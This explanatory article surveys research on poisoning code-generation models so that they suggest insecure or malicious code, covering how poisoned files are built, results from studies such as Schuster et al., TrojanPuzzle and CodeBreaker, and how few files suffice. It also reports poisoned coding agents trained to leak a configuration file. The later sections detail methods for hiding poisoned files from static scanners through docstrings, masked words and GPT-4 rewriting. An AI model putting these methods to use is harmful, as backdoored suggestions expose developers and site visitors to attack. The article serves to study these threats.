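# Poisoning code-generation models to suggest insecure or malicious code

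## How code assistants learn, and what it means to poison one

A code assistant is a tool built on a language model that suggests or writes program code for a developer. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2021, offered to finish the line or function a programmer was typing. Newer products such as Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, which are code assistants that also edit files, install software and run commands by themselves. The models behind all of these tools learned from code that other people wrote, much of it gathered from public websites with little vetting. To poison an assistant, an attacker plants material in a model's training data or in the sources an assistant consults, so that the assistant later recommends insecure or malicious code to developers with whom the attacker has no contact.

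Such an attack could reach many people. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

### From public code to a suggestion

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One widely used tokenizer splits "yaml", the name of a common file format, into "y" and "aml". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the suggestion is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, so the same unfinished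 code can lead to different suggestions.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. For a file made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula distinguishes safe code from unsafe code. If functions of a certain kind usually continue with a certain call in the training files, the model comes to suggest that call, whoever wrote the files and for whatever reason.

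*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the stages in which developers of code models apply this procedure. The first, pretraining, starts from random weights and uses a very large body of unlabelled text. The Stack v2, a public dataset that the survey calls the industry standard, holds about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages. Its creators took most of it from the Software Heritage archive of public source code and added discussions and proposed changes from GitHub, the largest host of public code. People who build such datasets remove duplicates, check licences and strip out personal data. These steps address quality and legal concerns more than hidden flaws.

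Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come, for instance, from a second model that imitates human preferences. Companies and hobbyists can also fine-tune a published model again on code they choose.

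In an editor, the assistant sends the code around the cursor to the model as a prompt, and the model continues it. A coding agent starts from a task described in ordinary language. It opens files in the repository (the project's folder of code), writes its changes, runs the tests, and adds the output of each step to the prompt for the next. Some assistants also look up documents or code at the time of use and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval. Text added this way changes the probabilities of the next token without changing the model's weights.

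### Two similar calls

Flask is a popular Python framework for building websites. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses it in an example that later researchers have adopted. A developer is writing a function that reads a visitor's username from the web request and shows a profile page. The function still needs one line, which inserts the username into an HTML template and returns the finished page.

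A clean model suggests `render_template()`. According to Flask's *Templates* page, this function turns on automatic escaping for HTML templates, which means Flask replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page, such as `<` and `>`, with codes that a browser displays as plain text. A poisoned model instead suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`, which bypasses Flask's escaping. The call does not look out of place, because Flask itself uses the Jinja template engine, and with an ordinary username the resulting page is the same.

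An outsider can now attack the site's visitors by preparing a link to the site with a small script where the username should be. When a visitor follows the link, the site copies the script into the page, and the visitor's browser runs it with the same permissions as the site's own scripts. This is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's *CWE-79* entry, attackers most often use the flaw to steal cookies, including the session information that keeps a visitor logged in. They can also send requests in the visitor's name or redirect the visitor to another site. The damage ranges "from an annoyance to complete account compromise" and is worst when the visitor is an administrator.

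A careful developer could still catch the line with static analysis, which checks code for flaws without running it. Semgrep, one such tool, recommends `render_template()` for showing data to users, and its public rules include one for the unsafe call in the example. CodeQL's *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False* documents a similar check. People who assemble training data can run the same tools on it, so Aghakhani and colleagues went on to look for ways to hide poisoned files from these tools.

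In the standard vocabulary, the payload is the insecure or malicious code that the attacker wants the model to produce, which in this example is the call that skips escaping. A payload could also be an instruction to install a package the attacker controls. The trigger is the feature of the developer's code or request that makes the model produce the payload, in this example a Flask function that is about to render a template. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears, so the poisoned model answers as a clean one would when asked to sort a list or parse a date.

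Researchers define "backdoor" differently. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) use the term only when the attacker has added a special marker to the training prompts, and they call the attack "poisoning" when an ordinary Flask function is enough. The wider sense of "backdoor" covers both cases because it counts the ordinary function as the trigger. The distinction matters in practice because a payload that any Flask developer can trigger reaches more victims, but a tester who tries typical Flask code also has a fair chance of finding it.

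### Where an attacker can get in

Public repositories are the most open route, since anyone can publish code on GitHub. The attacker must then get dataset builders to collect the files. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can inflate a repository's popularity figures, which dataset builders may use to choose what to include. The attacker in the Flask example works this way and needs only to control some of the files, with no knowledge of the model's architecture. The attack assumes that developers accept suggestions without much checking.

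Attackers can also poison fine-tuning sets. These are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so the same number of poisoned files makes up a larger share of the data. The model also trains on them late, so less ordinary code follows to dilute their effect. Many of these sets are public. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count more than 100,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

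Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The victim trains the model, so the attacker has to guess how the training will be done. Model poisoning means altering the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on bad examples and publishing the resulting weights. The attacker then controls every part of the training, including the formula it minimises, and the victim has no chance to filter out the poisoned files. However, the attacker has to persuade people to download the model. Fendley and colleagues put total downloads of the top four models on one model-hosting site at over 250 million. With either method, the altered model has to perform as well as before on everything unrelated to the trigger, because a visible drop would reveal the attack.

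The last opportunity to attack comes after training. If an assistant fetches documentation or sample code while it works, an attacker can plant the payload there without altering the model. Fendley and colleagues would not call this poisoning, because they reserve the word for attacks on training, but the developer ends up with the same bad line of code. The attack will probably work, since Sun and colleagues found that agents copy flaws from code they come across in a repository even when the flaws are accidental. They note that deliberate planting would exploit the same mechanism.

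### Insecure code without an attacker

Code models often write insecure code even when nobody has poisoned them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. Each task removes the function, file or larger part of the project that once contained the flaw, and a coding agent must rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%.

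One of the failures closely resembles the Flask example. The model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java component that imports uploaded YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, tested them, found and fixed a bug, and passed all 14 functional tests. Two other models chose the restricted YAML loader, but Kimi-K3 chose the default one, which carries out instructions embedded in the uploaded file, and its code failed all four security tests. A reviewer who saw only the finished file could not tell whether an attacker had caused the model to choose the default loader.

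Other benchmarks give figures close to those of Wu and colleagues. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that the agent OpenCode, using the model GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests 93.01% of the time and the security tests 28.49% of the time on *SusVibes*, a set of 186 Python tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a best result of 23.8% correct and secure code on *SecureVibeBench*, which has 105 tasks in C and C++. This agreement is limited evidence because all three benchmarks consist of places where human programmers had already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest cases. None of these figures measures the share of all AI-written code that is insecure.

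Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives a lower average from different tests, with 44% of coding tasks ending in a known vulnerability. Veracode sells security tools and has an interest in the subject, but its breakdown by type of flaw is useful. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders tamper with database commands, and only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, the flaw in the Flask example.

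How often a model writes secure code can depend heavily on the prompt and the surrounding code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working and secure code on 24.7% of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues. One added sentence asking for secure code raised that to 46.2%. Sun and colleagues gave the same model 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects and edited similar code elsewhere in each project to be either safe or flawed. On identical tasks, the model avoided the target flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it was flawed.

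### Counting only what the attack adds

If clean models also produce a given flaw, finding it in a poisoned model's output is weak evidence that the poisoning caused it. The attack's effect is how much more often the poisoned model produces the flaw than a clean model does. Both models must be tested on the same prompts, because the rate varies so much with the wording and the surrounding code.

Researchers test an attack with triggering prompts, which are unfinished pieces of code that contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that lead to the payload. Because suggestions for the same prompt vary, studies often report attack@k, the share of triggering prompts for which at least one of k suggestions contains the payload. Aghakhani and colleagues set aside 40 real files for each type of flaw, cut each file off just before the security-relevant code, and drew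 50 suggestions per file at each of three temperatures. They reported the highest of the three results, which favours the attacker.

An attack@k score depends heavily on k. If each suggestion independently had a 5% chance of containing the payload, the chance of seeing it at least once in k suggestions would be $1-(1-0.05)^k$, or 5% for one suggestion, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. Attack@1 measures the risk to a developer who takes the first suggestion, while attack@50 is closer to a test of whether the model has learned the payload at all.

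Aghakhani and colleagues also tested their prompts on the model before poisoning it. The model was a small one from Salesforce's CodeGen family, with 350 million parameters. It never produced the cross-site scripting flaw. For path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder, the clean model produced the flaw for 2.5% of prompts at k = 1 and 12.5% at k = 10, or one and five files out of 40. An attack@10 of 12.5% would therefore be good evidence that poisoning had worked in the Flask example, but not for path traversal. They measured this baseline before any fine-tuning, though, and fine-tuning on ordinary Python files might by itself change how often a flaw appears. A model fine-tuned on the same files without the poisoned ones would be a better control.

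The clean model made no insecure suggestions in the cross-site scripting test, whereas Veracode reported a pass rate of just 15% for the same flaw. The difference is probably due to the prompts, which came from files whose programmers had chosen `render_template()`, so the code above the missing line already pointed towards the safe call.

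## How planted code files change a model's suggestions

Research on this attack began before GitHub Copilot appeared. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues planted files in the training data of two code-completion models, which then suggested weak encryption. One was Pythia, from Microsoft's Visual Studio IntelliCode assistant. The researchers trained the other on Python code, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a little over 100 million parameters. Assistants at the time completed a single name or value and showed a short list of options with the model's confidence in each. Both models are obsolete, but later attacks mostly follow the same steps.

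### Building the poisoned files

The attacker begins by choosing a payload that a programmer might plausibly accept. Schuster and colleagues tried three:

- **ECB mode.** AES, a standard method of encryption, works on short blocks of data, and the programmer has to choose a mode that governs how it treats them. ECB encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks of the original produce identical blocks of encrypted text, and an eavesdropper can see the repetition.
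- **SSLv3.** This obsolete protocol for encrypted connections lets an attacker who sits between two computers steal login details. Programmers could easily accept it by mistake, because the safe and most common option in Python had the very similar name `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`.
- **Too few iterations.** Software turns a password into an encryption key by repeating a scrambling function many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess the password. The researchers took 1,000 repetitions as the minimum, and their payload was a lower number.

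Next, the attacker looks for code where programmers make this choice. The attacker cannot type in the victim's editor, so the trigger has to be code that the victim would write anyway. Schuster and colleagues searched popular Python repositories for lines that select an encryption mode, a protocol version or an iteration count.

They then took ordinary files from public repositories, inserted one of the collected lines at a random point in each, and replaced the original programmer's choice in that line with the payload. The files had to parse as valid Python but did not have to work, because training never runs the code. The researchers called this set of bad examples B, and in most experiments it held 800 files.

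With B alone, the model might start to suggest ECB after any mention of the AES module, even when the programmer only wants the module's block size, because the module's name comes just before ECB in hundreds of new files. A further set, U, prevents this with lines that use the module's other features correctly. The researchers left U out of their targeted attacks on GPT-2's training data, and in the ECB attack the share of correct first suggestions for these other features fell from 21% to 0%.

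An attacker may also want the payload to appear in only one project, where fewer people could notice it. To do this, the attacker looks for text that occurs in most of the project's files and almost nowhere else. For example, every file in a music downloader called NetEase opened with a comment containing the project's name. The attacker copies such text into the files in B and adds a set of good examples, G, which lack the project's text and contain the secure option for the same choice. Schuster and colleagues noted in a 2020 preprint of the study that B and G can use the same original files. The two versions of a file then differ only in the identifying text and the choice that follows.

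Finally, a model has to train on the files. Schuster and colleagues tried both data poisoning and model poisoning. An attacker who fine-tunes the model directly can train it to predict only the chosen completions instead of every token in the file.

### What the attack achieved

Schuster and colleagues tested the poisoned models on files the models had not trained on, inserting new lines that called for one of the three choices. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the payload was the model's top suggestion. Before the attack, that percentage was below 4% in every case.

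| Model and payload | Model poisoning, all projects | Model poisoning, targeted (target / elsewhere) | Data poisoning, all projects | Data poisoning, targeted (target / elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0 | 73.6 / 0.3 | 100.0 | 49.5 / 22.0 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0 | 69.6 / 0.8 | 90.5 | 46.3 / 25.0 |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 100.0 | 71.5 / 0.1 | 77.4 | 37.7 / 25.4 |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1 | 27.3 / 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
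| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7 | 58.2 / 3.3 | 39.5 | 96.7 / 11.7 |

With either method, GPT-2 went from never ranking ECB first to always doing so. When the attacker fine-tuned the model to target particular projects, ECB came first in 73.6% of cases, averaged over ten projects, and almost never in other code. Targeted data poisoning was much less precise. Even with B and G enlarged to 3,000 files each, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 22% of cases outside the target, probably mainly because the attacker didn't control training. In data poisoning, GPT-2 passed over its training data once and learned to predict every token, whereas in model poisoning it passed over the poisoned files five times and learned only the chosen completions.

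A payload that works on one model can fail on another. Pythia almost never ranked ECB first unless the researchers fine-tuned it for a target, although data poisoning did put ECB among its top five suggestions more often, in 92% of cases instead of 73%. Pythia could not learn the iteration payload because it does not predict numbers.

A poisoned model can also rank the payload first while giving it a low probability. After data poisoning, the payload, a low iteration count, was GPT-2's top suggestion in 77.4% of cases, but its average probability was only 24.5%. A modern assistant that samples its suggestions from such probabilities would produce the payload about a quarter of the time.

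The researchers also tried targeted model poisoning on three real projects. Before the attack, GPT-2 gave a probability of 92.9% to CBC and 3.8% to ECB, a less secure mode, in NetEase's encryption code. Afterwards it gave ECB 100.0%. In four comparable files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.6% to zero, so the good examples had made the model's suggestions safer outside the targeted project.

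Parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers built the poisoned files from the same 2,800 repositories that the models trained on, which a real attacker might not have. They also took each project's identifying text from the files they used to test the attack, whereas a real attacker would have only older versions of the victim's code.

The attack would have been hard to spot from the models' general performance. Clean GPT-2 had the right answer among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the versions with poisoned training data scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. Model poisoning lowered accuracy slightly more, to 91.1% at worst.

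### Why the payload appears in new code

The 800 bad examples have little in common apart from the inserted line. One might come from a game and another from a tool for resizing images. The rest of the file doesn't reliably predict the payload, so training links the payload to the few tokens just before it, which are the same or similar in every file. When a programmer in an unrelated project types a similar call, the model gives the payload a high probability.

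The poisoned files are a small part of the training data but can be a large part of what the model learns about one particular choice. Schuster and colleagues report that only 2% of the repositories in their training data contained code that selects an AES mode, which comes to about 56 repositories. Suppose that a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_s$ secure examples of the choice, the probability of the payload would be

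$$P = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_s}.$$

If each of the 56 repositories held five such lines, there would be 280 secure examples against 800 poisoned ones, and the payload would have a probability of 74%. Real models do more than count examples, but the calculation shows why an attacker only needs to outnumber the secure examples of one choice, not all the training data. General accuracy barely changes because most of the model's predictions concern code that has nothing to do with encryption, and because the poisoned files are normal code apart from the inserted lines.

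Good examples can strengthen a backdoor, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed with a very different payload. The researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's habits from such seemingly unrelated data, but this copy never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, a new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

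Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the German habit. The task makes up much more of the example than a single name, and training therefore credits the task. Clean examples show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their model, the share of the habit that carries over to new questions containing the trigger is

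$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula predicts that 5,000 poisoned examples produce a rate of 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these constants by hand, so the similarity between 76% and the measured 72% is not independent evidence for the formula. But the formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not raise the rate, and the German rate was zero when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

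Files that target a single project create the same ambiguity. In B, the encryption call always appears with the project's identifying text. Training on B alone would not teach a model that the text matters, so the model would probably suggest ECB in every project. G contains the call without the text, followed by a secure mode, so the model learns to suggest ECB only when the text is present.

### Poisoned answers to ordinary requests

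An attacker can also poison the pairs of requests and answers in a fine-tuning set. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) left the request unchanged and replaced the safe answer with an unsafe one that does the same job. In the answer to a request for a secure connection, for example, two small edits turned off the checks that confirm the other computer's identity. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of attack an "identity trigger", because the attacker adds nothing to the request and any similar request can produce the payload.

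The dataset held 823 pairs of descriptions and short Python snippets, and the flaws covered 24 CWE types. Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned between 5 and 40 examples at a time, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training set. They tested CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which were pre-trained on large amounts of code, and a simple Seq2Seq model trained from scratch. They then gave each model test descriptions that could lead to unsafe code, and checked every answer by hand.

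Models trained on the safe versions of the same examples produced no vulnerable answers, so the poison accounts for the whole effect. The Flask experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues lacked this control. With 20 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 33% to 41% for CodeT5+, 12% to 33% for CodeBERT and 6% to 9% for Seq2Seq, depending on the type of flaw. With more poisoned examples, the highest rate was 81%.

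The amount of poison explained 37% of the variation in attack success, the choice of model 35%, and the type of flaw less than 4%. Flaws that need only a changed name or number were still somewhat easier to teach than those that run over several lines. Seq2Seq wrote much worse code than the other two models. Its low attack success therefore doesn't show that it was secure, because a model that reproduces code unreliably will also reproduce planted flaws unreliably. More capable models may be easier to poison for this reason.

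These results apply to a small and unusual dataset. Each success rate rests on only 33 or 34 test descriptions, so one more vulnerable answer raises it by three percentage points. The attacker also replaced safe answers with unsafe ones, which someone who can only add files to a public collection could not do. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to notice because CodeBERT and CodeT5+ wrote equally correct code before and after poisoning. However, they measured correctness by comparing the characters of each answer with those of a reference solution, which is a weaker test than running the code, and even the clean models scored below 50%.

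### How few files are enough

Forty poisoned examples made up almost 6% of Cotroneo and colleagues' training set. No outsider could supply that share of a modern pretraining set, since even 0.1% of The Stack v2 would be 900 million tokens. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would protect models.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase,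 then random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

The poisoned model in this experiment produced gibberish after the trigger phrase, not insecure code. That behaviour is simple to learn and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other payloads. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, and this attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that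 turns a model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

There is good reason to doubt that 250 files would be enough for every kind of insecure code. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain an attacker's trigger phrase, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. But clean code contains many everyday triggers, such as Flask functions that render a template. Most of these functions presumably end in the safe call, and a larger training set contains more of them. For these triggers, $n_s$ in the frequency formula above grows with the training set, so the attacker has to increase $n_p$ to keep up. It is therefore more plausible that a constant number of files would be enough for a rare trigger than for code that any developer might write.

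Even with a trigger, insecure code seems harder to teach than some other behaviours. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four OpenAI models on 5,000 requests for web applications, each paired with an answer. In 25 to 100 of these examples, the request gave the year as 2025 and the answer contained a cross-site scripting flaw. In the rest, the year was 2024 and the answer was safe. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor, and only GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, at the highest dose. The same doses of slanted political articles gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a nearly maximal political bias. The comparison is not exact, because the political articles stood out from the book excerpts around them, while the poisoned code requests differed from the clean ones by a single digit in the year.

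Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models with up to 72 billion parameters to see whether larger models learn more readily from poisoned data. The larger models did so for harmful answers and political bias. For insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded the Gemma 2 family, which behaved differently.

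More recent experiments confirm that larger and newer models can learn insecure code, but they do not establish the minimum number of poisoned files needed. To test a detector, Yan and colleagues poisoned models of up to 34 billion parameters using four attacks, including one based on Schuster and colleagues' method. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write code without input checks in 95% of cases where the trigger was present. They fine-tuned the model themselves on roughly 13,600 to 32,700 examples per type of flaw, and an attacker who controls training has little reason to use as few examples as possible. They also found that vulnerable code taken straight from public repositories made poor training material because its quality was low and it did too many different things, so the number of files an attacker needs depends partly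 on how well the attacker writes them.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also depends on where the payload has to appear. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports an attack that trains coding agents built on Qwen3.5 models to leak a configuration file. With up to 10% of the training data poisoned, the agents sometimes leaked the file in settings that resembled their training, but never in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar settings, the average success rate was between 33% and 63% with 25% of the data poisoned, and between 84% and 95% with 50% poisoned. These amounts are far larger than those Souly and colleagues used. Testing only in familiar settings would have made poisoning 10% or less of the data look more effective than it was.

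Training settings can matter as much as the number of planted files. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes attacks that make a model write false descriptions of code, some of which succeeded with less than 0.01% of the data poisoned. With a fixed trigger and 0.05% of the data poisoned, the attack on the model CodeT5 succeeded more than 30% of the time when training adjusted the weights after every example. When training averaged over several examples before each adjustment, the same attack never succeeded. Someone who plants files in public repositories usually cannot know which setting the developer will use, and so cannot work out in advance how many files to plant.

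## Hiding poisoned files from security scanners

Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files contain the payload as ordinary program code, so anyone who runs static analysis on the training data can find and delete the files. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned files the same way for the Flask example, and Semgrep's public rule for the unsafe call matched every one. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) ran a similar check in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* for seven types of flaw, each with 2,800 poisoned and 400 clean files. Semgrep flagged between 2,320 and 2,810 files for six of the types, but only 1,120 for path traversal, because its path traversal rule ignores the unsafe call unless a visitor's input reaches it.

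An attacker who expects such a filter needs files that teach the model the payload without matching any of its rules. Some known methods hide the payload only in the training files, while others also disguise the code that the developer later receives.

### Payloads in comments

A scanner such as Semgrep parses a file into its calls, names and values and compares these with its rules. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so scanners generally skip them. But comments still affect training, because a token in a comment counts towards the loss like any other. Aghakhani and colleagues exploit this difference in their COVERT attack by putting the poisoned example in a docstring, a block of text that Python programmers normally use to describe what a function does.

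The docstring has to hold the whole example. If it held only the payload, the model would learn to suggest the payload inside docstrings, where it does no harm. When the docstring also contains the rest of the file, the tokens just before the payload are the same as in a developer's working code, so the model suggests the payload in working code too.

COVERT fails if the model's developer searches the raw text of every file, including comments, for known payloads. Stripping all comments before training also defeats it, but this removes useful training data. Aghakhani and colleagues cite industry and academic work on the value of comments for code suggestion.

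### A word missing from the training files

TrojanPuzzle, the other attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, gets past a text search because no poisoned file contains the complete payload. In the Flask example, the attacker leaves out the word "render". The attack relies on the same word appearing near the top of most Flask files, in the line that imports `render_template`. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file and, in each copy, replaces "render" in both the import line and the payload with the same random word. One copy might use "Home" and another "All". Neither a search for the complete call nor the Semgrep rule finds a match.

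The random words force the model to learn a pattern. CodeGen, the model in this experiment, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. If the missing word is equally likely to be any of them, a model that guesses adds

$$-\log \frac{1}{50{,}000} \approx 10.8$$

to the loss at that position. A model that copies the word from the import line adds almost nothing, so training favours copying.

CodeGen can learn this because it is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Before a transformer predicts a token, its attention layers weight each earlier token by relevance and combine information from those with the highest weights. The import line can therefore influence the payload from many lines away. Ordinary code probably provides many examples to learn this from, since programmers import a name once and then repeat it throughout the file.

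When a developer later writes a Flask function, the file already contains "render" in its import line. The model copies the word into the payload and completes a call that never appeared in the poisoned files. Rubel and colleagues tested the copying directly in a path-traversal attack by putting new random words in the prompt. The CodeGen model with about 350 million parameters copied the word into the payload in 62% of suggestions, compared with 73% for the model with about 2 billion and 76% for the one with about 6 billion. The models almost never produced the word when it wasn't in the prompt.

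The attack therefore works only if the developer's file supplies the missing word. Aghakhani and colleagues found 1,345 files that called `render_template`, and 98% had a suitable import line. The figure was 92% for unsafe loading of YAML files (CWE-502), 88% for path traversal and 37% for SQL injection (CWE-89), where the missing part was a pair of quotation marks. The paper's reviewers objected that the method does not work for arbitrary flaws and asked for an example of improper input validation (CWE-20). The researchers accepted the general point but said they had left out this flaw because they could not find real code to test it on.

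### What hiding costs the attacker

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They made the poisoned files from ten originals, each copied 16 times. The open attack and COVERT don't need copies, but they used them anyway to keep the comparison fair. The table shows attack@10 in per cent, averaged over the four flaws. Unless the table says otherwise, the figures are also averaged over results after one, two and three passes through the training data.

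| Model and training data | Open payload | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 41.9 | 41.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, after the third pass | 36.9 | 36.3 | 16.9 |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36.3 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35.4 | 34.6 | 18.5 |
| The same, after the third pass | 28.8 | 28.1 | 15.0 |

Moving the payload into docstrings made almost no difference to the success rate, while leaving out a word, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved it. With 10 suggestions per prompt, the smaller model produced the four payloads for an average of 3.75% of prompts before fine-tuning, so even TrojanPuzzle added about 17 percentage points. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the rates rose to 56.9% for payloads in code, 54.6% for payloads in docstrings and 38.5% for TrojanPuzzle.

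Doubling the training set to 160,000 files halved the share of poisoned files but had little effect on the attacks' success, and for path traversal this held even with 240,000 files. Like Souly and colleagues' results, this suggests that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share. The larger model was slightly harder to poison on average, although after one pass over the training data TrojanPuzzle was more successful against it (26.9%) than against the smaller one (18.1%).

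The Flask example was the hardest of the four, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of its payload. That payload occurred seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for the path-traversal payload and 87 times for the unsafe YAML call. They expect the model's original training data to be similar. If so, the poisoned files had to make the model likely to suggest a call that had rarely appeared in that data.

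More training weakened all the attacks, which surprised the researchers because image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely as training goes on. When training for the path-traversal attack was extended from two passes to ten, attack@10 fell from 72.5% to 45% for the open payload, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle. The researchers do not explain the decline. After seeing the same few files repeatedly, the model may have begun to memorise them individually and rely less on the general pattern. This would fit TrojanPuzzle's steeper fall, since a model that has memorised each file's random word can reproduce it without the copying rule.

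Testing the models' general coding ability did not reliably reveal the poisoning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the small poisoned models solved 14.6% within 50 attempts after the third pass of fine-tuning, compared with 17.7% for a clean model with the same amount of fine-tuning. The poisoned 2.7-billion-parameter models solved about 34.5%, compared with 31.7% for their clean counterpart.

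### Disguising the payload itself

COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload during training, but the model suggests it to the developer as plain, working code. A scanner in the developer's editor can flag that code with the same rule that would have caught an openly poisoned file. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness with an attack called CodeBreaker. CodeBreaker keeps the payload in working code, so stripping comments doesn't remove it, but changes how it is written until scanners no longer recognise it.

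Poisoned files can evade security scanners because a static-analysis rule describes only particular ways of writing a flaw. Yan and colleagues sorted the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three groups. Some rules match a piece of text, some check a fixed value such as a setting that turns off a safeguard, and some follow data from one part of the program to another. A programming language usually offers other ways to write the same operation, and a rule that doesn't cover them will miss the flaw.

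GPT-4 rewrites the code to disguise it. A program ranks the versions by how many of three scanners (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) they evade and how closely their structure resembles the original, then prompts GPT-4 to improve the best ones. Yan and colleagues then checked the results with CodeQL and SonarCloud to see whether the disguise would also work against scanners that had not been used in the rewriting.

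The researchers tested 15 vulnerabilities, which needed only three or four rounds of rewriting each on average. For flaws that SonarCloud had a rule for, between 94% and 100% of the rewritten payloads evaded it. CodeQL was harder to evade, with pass rates between 62% and 100%. Using GPT-4 made a large difference. When the researchers used 20 existing rewriting techniques instead, they got two payloads that passed all five scanners for one flaw and none for two others.

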